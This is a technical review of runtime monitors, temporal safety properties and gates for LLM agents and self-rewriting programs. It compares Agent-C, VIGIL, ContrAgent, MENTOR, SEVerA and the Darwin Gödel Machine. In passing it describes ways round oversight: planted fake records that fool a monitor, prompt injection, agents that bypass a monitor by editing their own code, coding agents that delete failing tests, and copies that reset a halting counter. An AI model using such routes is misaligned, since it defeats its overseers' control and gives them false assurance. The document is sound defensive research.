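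Requirement 3 (completion of the task) can be written as a safety property if the end of the run is treated as an action, `end`. "The task is done before the run ends" then becomes "no `end` before `done`", which a monitor can enforce by refusing `end` until `done` has occurred. The monitor still can't make the agent succeed. An agent that can't do its task may keep trying to end the run, and if a limit on the number of calls stops it, the run ends with the requirement unmet.

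### One run under Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a monitor called Agent-C and test it on customer service. In their online shop, an agent must identify a customer before it looks up an order. In simplified form, the rule is

∀ t : call(t) = details(o) ⇒ ∃ t′ < t : call(t′) = find_user ∧ output(t′) = owner(o).

Here t and t′ are positions in the run and o is an order. Agent-C looks up the order's owner with a read-only function that the tool developers supply. A second rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card.

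For each proposed call, Agent-C gives a solver the run so far, the call and all the rules. The solver looks for a way to complete the run that satisfies the rules, and Agent-C allows the call only if the solver finds one. Suppose that a customer, Sofia Li, wants to return a camera. She paid by credit card but asks for the refund to go to a PayPal account. Under these two rules, the run could go as follows:

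| The model proposes | What the solver finds | What Agent-C does |
|---|---|---|
| Look up Sofia's order | No earlier call identified a user | Discards the call and makes the model generate again |
| Find the user ID for Sofia's e-mail address | Neither rule restricts this call | Runs it, and the output is Sofia's ID |
| Look up Sofia's order | The ID from the earlier call matches the order's owner | Runs it |
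| Return the camera, with the refund to PayPal | PayPal is neither the original payment method nor a gift card | Discards the call and makes the model generate again |
| Tell Sofia that PayPal is not possible | The run can end here without breaking a rule | Ends the run and marks it as safe |

The first call fails because the rule requires an earlier successful identification, and no later event can supply one. The third call would also have failed if the e-mail address had belonged to another customer.

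If Agent-C has access to a model's probabilities for the next pieces of text, it can regenerate a rejected call by going back to the point just before the call and continuing from there. Commercial providers don't expose all these probabilities, so Agent-C must prompt their models again from the start. After a set number of failed attempts, it records an error message for the model to read before its next try. Regenerating calls, like the notifications that Schneider considered, enforces no more policies than halting does, but it gives the agent a chance to finish its task.

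Agent-C can also express obligations, such as that the agent must close every file it opens. The solver allows the agent to open a file because a later call could close it. If the model writes its final answer while the file is still open, Agent-C marks the end of the run as an error and returns no answer. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run whose end is marked safe complies with the policy, but the proof does not cover runs that end in an error.

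The solver has two minutes for each check. Agent-C allows a call only after a positive result, so if time runs out, it rejects the call even if the call is acceptable. This preserves soundness but reduces transparency.

### Block, guide or refuse to finish

*VIGIL* monitors agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. Its policy language has six ready-made forms, including prohibitions, preconditions and later responses, and it can link two steps that use the same value. In one example, software for a self-driving car estimates how the camera has moved and must validate that same estimate, not some other file, before using it to find moving objects. If a call breaks the rule, VIGIL blocks it and identifies the step at fault. The operator can then halt the run, ask the user or return to an earlier state.

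*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent. Each of its contracts combines a guarantee by the agent with an assumption about the environment, such as that an outside service supplies valid authorizations. ContrAgent can block a call, redirect it to a safe alternative or pass the decision to a person. It also sends the agent a short explanation, such as that the agent must check the refund policy first.

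Both systems treat open-ended obligations differently from prohibitions. VIGIL checks at the end of the run whether they were met. It classes them as safety properties, although they are not in Alpern and Schneider's sense. ContrAgent reminds the agent of any unmet obligation at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still does not act. The owners can also require the agent's next call to fulfil the obligation, in which case ContrAgent rejects any other call. This shortest possible deadline turns the obligation into a safety property.

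*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the strategy templates from *Follow the STARs* to agents that follow written manuals. In its example, an agent booking a business trip must check the distance before booking, may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km, and must eventually get a confirmed booking. The last requirement is an open duty from the start. MENTOR blocks calls that break the rules, suggests a call that would help, and refuses the closing call `done` while a duty is open. It stops when the agent reaches its call limit. If no seats are left and the manual makes no exception, the agent can only use up its remaining calls.

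MENTOR can give its guidance as text, or it can change the model's probabilities for its next call, much as the shields in *Follow the STARs* do.

The four monitors also differ in how early they detect that a run can no longer succeed. For example, requirement 2 calls for an answer to every edit before the run ends, and an added rule might forbid tests and rollbacks after a `deploy`. The sequence `edit, deploy` breaks neither rule yet, but no continuation can satisfy both. VIGIL and ContrAgent check each rule separately, so they allow the `deploy`. ContrAgent's developers can find conflicts between contracts in advance, but this analysis does not block individual calls. Agent-C checks all rules together and rejects the `deploy`.

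Agent-C's solver checks only that the rules allow some continuation, not that the program can carry it out. If the program had deleted its rollback routine, the solver would still treat a future `rollback` as possible, unless a rule stated that the deletion prevents it. MENTOR treats the run as a game in which the environment chooses the results of the calls, so it can also reject a call if an unfavourable result would make a violation unavoidable. As with other shields, this works only for results that its model includes.

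### Violations and completed tasks

The table compares agents with and without each monitor. Every figure comes from the team that developed the monitor.

| Monitor and model | Benchmark | Violations without and with the monitor | Completion without and with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ-bench, shop | 7%, 0% | 77%, 80% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ-bench, airline | 30%, 0% | 42%, 44% |
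| Agent-C, Qwen3-32B | τ-bench, shop | 62%, 0% | 26%, 53% |
| ContrAgent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | SOPBench | 68%, 2% | 91%, 90% |
| MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini | MANTRA, shop | Included in completion | 21%, 40% |
| MENTOR, Qwen3 | AgentOrca, bank | Included in completion | 37%, 80% |

These rates do not measure quite the same things. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy. An unmonitored agent that finished its task but broke a rule gets no credit, so part of Agent-C's gain may come from better compliance and not from more finished work. SOPBench tests agents on standard operating procedures. Xiao and colleagues measure violations on tasks that the procedure forbids and completion on tasks that it permits, so their two rates are independent. For MENTOR, a task counts only if the agent completes it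 in compliance with the manual in all five runs. (AgentOrca is the same benchmark as SOPBench under another name, but the different models and scores rule out a direct comparison.)

On the airline tasks, Agent-C eliminated all violations, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed more than half of the tasks. ContrAgent's results distinguish the monitor's effect from the model's more clearly. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ContrAgent still prevented violations in 98% of forbidden tasks, but completion of the permitted tasks fell from 90% to 68%. In healthcare, one of the seven domains, even the stronger model completed fewer tasks with ContrAgent (83%) than without it (90%). The agent received the message about the blocked call and could have tried again, but did not.

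Guards that misjudge permitted calls can reduce task completion far more. Xiao and colleagues also tried a second language model as the guard. It prevented forbidden tasks as well as ContrAgent did, but the agent completed only 24% of the permitted ones. Kamath and colleagues found a similar result with DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether agents follow a policy. With Qwen3-32B in the shop, DynaGuard lowered completion from 26% to 10% and still let violations through in 23% of runs.

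*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, calls this loss the verifier tax. Its main evidence is a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions on τ-bench, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Agent-C's results on the same benchmark are much better, possibly because its rules closed more of these routes or because it made the model generate a new call immediately. Guidance also seems to help, since Anand and colleagues observed that agents under other guards often kept repeating a blocked call.

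The evidence is thin on both sides. Dantas and colleagues note that the verifier tax rests on a single study that nobody has independently replicated. They give the lowest certainty grade to seven of the nine main claims they assess.

Other results measure detection rather than task completion. On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. In live use, false alarms would block permitted behaviour. VIGIL also found violations in 34 of 216 runs with real skills, including a defect in NVIDIA's specifications that the company acknowledged.

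Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs instead of running an agent, so they have no task completion rates. They used metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to data and elapsed time, for example to require that an export have consent from the past 24 hours. Five general rules required approval before risky actions such as deletions and payments. In AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In STAC, where attackers split a harmful plan into innocent-looking steps, they flagged 71.8% of attacks.

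The false alarms come from the recordings, not the logic. AgentDojo gives the agent a single instruction with no further user input, so no user can approve an action. Every risky action therefore counts as unapproved, and the rules amount to a list of suspicious tools. Neither benchmark records the time of each call, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits.

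### What perfect compliance covers

Agent-C's 100% compliance follows largely from its design. If the evaluation uses the same formal rules as the monitor, a monitor that blocks every violation always scores 100%. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy into formal rules that differed from the handwritten ones, and compliance was again 100%. The score shows that Agent-C enforces the rules it has, but not that those rules express what the owners want.

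Even a short formal rule can miss part of its intended meaning. The shop's written policy permits refunds to an *existing* gift card, but Kamath and colleagues' formal condition accepts any payment method whose name contains `gift_card`. Unless another rule or the refund tool checks that the card exists and belongs to the customer, a refund could go to a stranger's card. Automatic translation doesn't easily solve this problem, since on one benchmark in the survey, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

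Some violations fall outside the monitor's rules. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, and their contracts caught 75.1% of them. Giving the monitor perfect information about whether the decisive action had succeeded raised this only to 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to gaps in what the contracts cover.

The monitor also needs a correct mapping from tool calls to the actions in its rules. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by keywords in their names. They first treated `ack`, short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, but it wrongly matched the names of tools for the messaging service Slack. This and a similar error lowered detection on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 61.6%. The corrected mapping still fully agreed with hand-assigned labels for only 47 of 54 tools. On STAC, three established monitoring programs, one of them formally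 verified, flagged the same 347 attacks as the team's own monitor, which suggests that it evaluated the formulas correctly.

An attacker can also tamper with the history a monitor relies on. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that permits transfers only to payees that appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, the rule reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, but it also reduced detection from 79% to 70%. When the attacker planted one line that looked like an account record, the monitor accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had flagged before. The researchers then counted a payee as known only if the name came from the response to a lookup the agent had made. This defeated the attack without lowering detection, although an attacker who controls the lookup tool could still succeed.

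Finally, the guarantee covers only the calls that the monitor sees, so it depends on Schneider's condition of complete mediation. VIGIL assumes a complete record of tool calls, but that record may omit what happens inside a script that a call starts. Calls also go unseen if an agent can edit its own code in a way that bypasses the monitor. Other harm involves no forbidden call. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% never led to a malicious tool call. Some of these distracted the agent from its task, and others took effect through its written reply.

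### The balance between safety and liveness

Dantas and colleagues define a safety property of a plan as any temporal formula over its finite run, so their definition includes obligations that Alpern and Schneider would call liveness properties. They measure how well the agent does its task separately, using the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and in compliance with the policy.

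Most of the example rules for these systems are prohibitions or preconditions. Both rules in the Agent-C example and all five general rules on AgentDojo and STAC are of this kind, and an agent that never calls a tool satisfies them all. VIGIL, Agent-C and ContrAgent can also express obligations, but these are mostly obligations to follow one action with another, such as confirming a refund. MENTOR goes further by making the assigned task itself an obligation, but the agent still has to carry it out. Even with MENTOR's guidance, GPT-5.4 mini failed at least one of its five attempts on 60% of the tasks in the MANTRA shop.

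## What a monitor can guarantee when the program rewrites itself

Agent-C and similar monitors check a model's calls without knowing how the model chose them. Schneider's halting monitor doesn't use the target's code either. The proof that this monitor works covers every sequence of actions that any program could attempt, so it still applies after a program rewrites itself with an `edit`.

Suppose a monitor enforces requirement 1 (no untested deployment) on a program that attempts `edit, pass, deploy, edit, deploy`. By the last step, the program may share no lines with the original. But the second `edit` has returned the automaton to the state "untested", so the monitor halts the program before the second `deploy`.

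### Which guarantees survive an edit

Edit automata also work for arbitrary programs, so their guarantees survive edits too, including the one for requirement 2 (an answer to every edit). Other guarantees rest on assumptions about the program that an edit can make false:

| Guarantee | What it assumes about the program | After an edit |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor that works for every program | Nothing | Holds if the monitor is intact and still sees every action |
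| A proof or static analysis of the code | The exact code | Someone has to repeat it for the new code |
| A monitor made for one program | Facts about how this program behaves | Holds only if the facts are still true |
| A shield that keeps a goal within reach | Which actions are possible | Holds only if they are still possible |
| Success through the program's own helpful steps | A minimum probability of each helpful step | Holds only if the new code keeps to this minimum |

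For example, halting the program at its hundredth failed test is transparent only if the program would otherwise keep failing tests forever. If an edit fixes the defect causing the failures, the monitor may stop a run that would have met requirement 4 (an end to failed tests) on its own.

Even the first guarantee has two conditions. First, the edit must not damage the monitor. If the monitor is code inserted into the target, as in Schneider and Erlingsson's prototypes, the owners must protect that code or insert it again into every new version. Second, the monitor must recognize the new code's actions. An edit might add a network library that lets the program deploy code on another computer, and a monitor that watches only the local `deploy` command would miss this.

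The `edit` action is also easy to define too narrowly. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists what such agents update: model weights, memory entries, tool definitions, skill libraries, workflow rules and parts of their architecture. An agent that saves an instruction for its later runs to skip a check has changed its own behaviour without editing a code file. According to the survey, harmful influences of this kind can stay dormant across sessions and accumulate over many rounds of change.

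### The edit as a monitored action

A monitor can control self-edits like any other action. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) argues that if a robot's use of a software module needs control at runtime, so does replacing that module. The monitor could block every `edit`, but requirement 1 lets the program write any code and has the monitor intervene only when the program tries to put untested code into use.

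*Exo* (2026) describes an agent system with such a gate. The agent can read and edit the code that runs it, using its ordinary tools. To deploy a new version, it must send a request to a protected component called the guardian, which builds the version and activates it only if it passes a check. The guardian runs separately from the code it replaces, and the system records every request and its outcome. The agent must also go through the guardian to return to an earlier version. Our two-state automaton lacks this rule, so it would let the program pass a test, roll back to an untested version and deploy that.

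By default, however, the guardian checks only that the code builds, so a version that builds and then does nothing would pass. *Exo* suggests that a better check could observe the new version's behaviour for longer.

The gate also guarantees nothing if the program can edit the test. A single edit that makes the test always pass would satisfy requirement 1 from then on. This is a realistic concern, since *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites coding agents that deleted failing tests instead of fixing the bugs. The program must therefore be unable to modify either the test or the monitor.

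Some systems allow changes to the rules themselves. *Nidus* (2026) presents an engineering system that stores its rules together with the work they govern. Every change, including a change to the rules, must pass a check against the current rules. "Every change complies with the rules in force" is a safety property, but a program could satisfy it while removing the rules one by one, as long as no remaining rule forbids the next removal. *Nidus* therefore includes permanent rules that block removals. The component that evaluates the rules also stays outside this process, and the owners must trust it.

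### Claims about everything a new version will do

Owners usually want the new version not only to pass a test but also to keep pursuing its goal, and to be better at it than the old version.

Suppose a program that rewrites itself has the goal of completing every task in an endless queue. The new version may stop working after any finite number of tasks, and it may still catch up after any delay. A monitor that has seen only a finite prefix of the execution therefore cannot confirm or refute that the new version has kept the goal. If the goal is only to avoid a forbidden action, the monitor could detect a violation when it happened but could never rule out a future one, because the new version could behave exactly like the old one for a million actions and then differ.

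The claim that the new version is better compares two programs:

E[reward of the new version] > E[reward of the old version].

Like requirement 5 (the success rate), this depends on the probabilities of many executions, so the monitor can't determine it from a single one. The monitor also can't observe what the old version would have done once the new version has replaced it. The owners could run both versions on the same tasks, but they would get only an estimate of the difference.

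Reading the code can't settle these claims in general either, because of Rice's theorem. A gate therefore has to give the owners some other reason to believe the claim before the `deploy`. Researchers have tried proofs and benchmarks.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The initial program p has one part that works on the problem and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, the environment, and the costs and rewards of what the machine does. Its aim is to maximize a utility such as

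u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

This is the total reward that the machine can expect between the present time t and the end of its life T, given its own state s and the state of its environment. The machine proceeds as follows:

1. It runs small programs that write proofs line by line. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference, so no false step can enter a proof.
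2. These programs can also write a candidate rewrite, called `switchprog`.
3. The machine checks whether the last line proves that running `switchprog` now gives a higher utility than leaving p as it is.
4. If so, it runs `switchprog`, which may replace any part of p, including the part that searches for proofs.

If p stays as it is, the search can continue and may find a better rewrite later. The proof must therefore show that changing p now is better than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search strategy.

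The third step is a gate like requirement 1, but it requires a proof instead of a `pass`. If the axioms are true, a proof can establish a claim about all future behaviour, which no observation can. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain pair of input bits arrives. A proof could show that a rewrite will make these bits arrive more often, but not that the owners want this. The theorem also concerns expected utility, so a rewrite proved useful may still turn out badly.

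Schneider's monitor must be isolated from the program it monitors, whereas the check that accepts or rejects a Gödel machine's rewrites is part of the program being rewritten. The first accepted rewrite could remove this check, and the only protection is that the machine must first prove that removing it increases utility.

The machine may also never rewrite itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber concludes that even a machine with unlimited resources must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful. A real machine must also ignore improvements if it can't find the proof in the time and memory available.

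### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that proving that a self-modification is beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, a tool for running tests would seem to help a coding agent, but it may confuse the agent on projects with a different setup. They therefore replaced the proof with a benchmark.

Their system starts with an archive that contains one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The model's weights never change, but the agent can rewrite the code around it. In each round,

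1. the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring,
2. the parent examines records of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature,
3. it adds this feature to a copy of its own code, which creates a new agent,
4. the system tests the new agent, first on 10 tasks and then on more if it does well, and
5. the new agent enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit code.

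After 80 rounds, the best agents did much better than the original. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gains carried over to other language models and to a benchmark that had played no part in the search:

| Test | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairs to Python projects) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| The same agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
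| The same agents with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot (several programming languages), 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Agent developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Most of the improvement seems genuine, since much of it transfers. But the Polyglot results show a weakness of using benchmarks as gates. The original agent scored about the same on the 50 tasks as on the full benchmark, whereas the best agent scored 7 percentage points lower on the full benchmark. The search had selected the best agent for its score on those 50 tasks, so luck and specialization probably account for part of that score.

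The risk of accepting a useless edit grows with the number proposed. If a gate lets each useless edit through with a probability of 5%, the probability that at least one of 80 gets through is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98%.

Entry to the archive shows only that an agent's code compiles and that the agent can still edit code. It does not show that the agent is better than its parent, because scores only influence which agents become parents. Zhang and colleagues have a good reason for this leniency, since a strict gate can block a path to a better program. Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score at first, and a gate that required improvement at every step would have rejected them.

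The agents cannot edit the procedure that maintains the archive and selects parents. They also run in isolated environments with time limits. Other designs relax the first restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents make the self-modification procedure itself editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor of the Darwin Gödel Machine, judges agents by how productive their line of descendants is. This measure is closer to what the Gödel machine tries to prove, but it is still an estimate.

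A monitor can ensure that every version passes its check before going into use, but not that the check measures the goal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if a benchmark leaves out safety or robustness, repeated self-improvement could make the agents less safe or robust with each generation. They suggest exploring, as one remedy, a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

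### Testing edits for side effects

A narrow check can miss damage elsewhere even when it measures the right thing. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, studied agents that write rules for their own future behaviour after a failure. A separate program decides which rules become permanent. Where possible, it repeats up to three recorded sessions with the failure and up to two in which something worked well, this time with the new rule. If Δⱼ(s) is the change in score j in session s, and f is the score that revealed the failure, the rule must satisfy

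(∃ s : Δ_f(s) ≥ 0.05) ∧ (∀ s ∀ j : Δⱼ(s) > −0.05),

where the first s ranges over the sessions with the failure. The rule thus has to improve at least one of them without making any score much worse in any repeated session.

The agents proposed 2,306 rules in 16 runs, and the gate accepted 1,244. Of the 383 rules it rejected after repeating sessions, 211 (55%) had helped with the failure they were meant to fix but damaged something that used to work. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211. The gate checked at most two sessions for side effects each time, so it probably missed other damage.

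On Terminal-Bench, where agents work on the command line, repeating a session was impractical. The gate instead checked whether the failure became rarer over the next three sessions, and it rejected no rules. This weaker check also comes too late for requirement 1, because a rule must already be in use before its trial can begin, so the gate can only decide whether to keep it.

Rules that pass individually can also do harm together. Safety properties under a halting monitor can be combined without this problem. In one run on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, the agent began slightly ahead of an unmodified agent and ended slightly behind, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every permanent rule had passed the gate. A check of all the rules together missed the decline, partly because it covered only recorded failures and was meant to detect larger drops.

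In all 16 comparisons, the agents completed more of their tasks with the system than without it, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not test a version that accepted every rule immediately, so the results do not show how much the gate contributed. Runs with the system took 1.7 to 7 times as long. The design assumes that the agent cannot edit the gate and does not try to get around it.

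### A proof that survives retraining

Proofs about a program usually need repeating after each edit. SEVerA, a system by Banerjee and colleagues, avoids this when the only change is to the parameters of models the program calls. A language model first writes agent programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The system then tunes the models those programs call to improve results.

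Each call to a model has a contract, a condition that the output must meet. The program checks each output against the contract. If the output fails, the program calls the model again with information about the error. After a fixed number of failures, it uses a simple fallback that provably meets the contract. The verifier uses only the contracts to prove that the whole program satisfies the owners' rules.

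SEVerA's proof makes no assumption about the models' parameters, so it remains valid however much tuning changes them. If the system writes a new program, it has to prove that program correct separately. A guarantee therefore holds only for the changes its proof covers. Schneider's proof covers all programs, while SEVerA's covers all parameter values of the models within one program. But SEVerA's proof remains valid after retraining only because the program checks every output while it runs, so it too depends on a kind of monitor.

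Banerjee and colleagues report no violations in any of their tests, as the design implies. The agents also did well at their tasks:

| Task | SEVerA | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Making Dafny programs verifiable (HumanEvalDafny) | 97.0% | 86.9% for the best other method |
| Turning word problems into formulas (GSM-Symbolic) | 66.0% | 44.7% for the best method that restricts the model's output directly |
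| Airline customer service (τ²-bench), with the small model Qwen3-8B | 52.6% | Lower for Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The proof does not guarantee that the agent will complete its task. In the first task, the agent receives a Dafny program and has to add annotations that let the verifier prove it correct. To prevent cheating, the contract forbids any other change to the program. The fallback returns the program unchanged, so an agent that always used it would obey every rule and never complete a task. Banerjee and colleagues found that many programs that met the rules earned very little reward, and called them "safe but ineffective". They therefore treat task success as a separate aim of the tuning, without a guarantee.

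### Programs that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that provably halt. The paper assumes that a computable function J(i, o) determines whether an output o is acceptable for an input i. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether all its outputs are acceptable. But if a program always halts, its owners can wait for its output, apply J and replace an unacceptable output with a harmless default.

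This filter is sound for any program that halts. Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable in advance, but this is true only if the length of inputs is limited. With inputs of at most L bits, an algorithm can try them all, though this would take far too long for realistic L. If there is no limit, take any program M, and let N be a program that reads a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs something forbidden if M has halted by then. N always halts, but it produces a forbidden output for some n if and only if M halts, so an algorithm that could check every such N would solve the halting problem.

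Melo and colleagues suggest two ways to ensure halting. One is a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. The other is a utility that falls with time,

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and the cost C(t) keeps growing until it exceeds every possible reward. The counter is a deadline, so a halting monitor can enforce it. The falling utility is only an incentive, which works if the program actually maximizes U and has the option to stop. A program that rewrites itself might also change C.

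The counter would guarantee requirement 4. It would also guarantee requirement 2 if the system reserved its last step for a `rollback`. Requirement 1 doesn't need the counter. Like any deadline, the counter cannot make the program complete its task (requirement 3), and it may lower the success rate (requirement 5).

A self-modifying program can get around the counter if it can start an edited copy of itself with the counter reset to zero. Every copy halts, but the chain of copies may continue forever. Melo and colleagues point out that, in general, a loop around a halting model can remove the guarantee. The counter therefore has to be outside the program and cover all its copies.

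They present no experiments, and they state that halting does not make a system aligned. It only makes alignment easier to check.

### Are safety properties enough?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of dangerous AI systems supply a mathematical model of the system's environment, a specification of acceptable effects, and either a proof that the system meets the specification or a reliable bound on the risk that it doesn't. They argue that tests alone are insufficient because testers can overlook failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

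Dalrymple and colleagues' near-term examples include hard limits, such as machines for making DNA that cannot produce certain pathogens, or AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. These are safety properties in Schneider's sense. Such a physical limit would apply to every version of a program that rewrites itself, without a new proof for each edit. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a specification can be fully satisfied, to relieve the pressure to optimize. A program that maximizes a reward can always try for more, but one that only has to stay within limits gains nothing by going further once it is inside them.

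Later work supports parts of this case. Melo and colleagues conclude that guarantees should come from a system's architecture rather than from attempts to correct the system afterwards. Banerjee and colleagues found that strict rules helped their system find better agents by eliminating bad candidates early.

An idle program satisfies such limits. This is acceptable if the limits only have to prevent a catastrophe, since a DNA machine that makes nothing is harmless, but not for a medical system that has to recognize a disease in time. Dalrymple and colleagues do not rely on safety properties alone. They state that they use "safety" for the most important requirements in general, not in Alpern and Schneider's strict sense. Their specification for a household robot, for instance, includes cleaning rooms and bringing people things, which a monitor cannot guarantee by halting the program.

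Another objection is that many harms do not correspond to any particular action. Whether advice is harmful, for example, depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a program optimizes for the substitute. Dantas and colleagues add that the steps of a plan can each look plausible but be catastrophic together. In the studies they reviewed, the guarantees of runtime monitors covered only single steps or short sequences.

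Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model of the environment can connect actions to their consequences. They argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to be a serious danger, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. That seems plausible, but the system's owners might not have such a model or be able to understand it. Small errors in the model also add up. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, they put the chance that a proven guarantee holds for n steps at no less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

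Hard limits therefore seem able to provide most of the protection where a harm can happen only through a few identifiable actions, such as making a pathogen or transferring money, and where doing nothing is acceptable. Self-modification makes even these limits harder to choose. The monitor will enforce a limit on every later version, but even if the limit blocks every harmful route the first version could find, a more capable successor may find another. The owners have to review the limits whenever the program improves.
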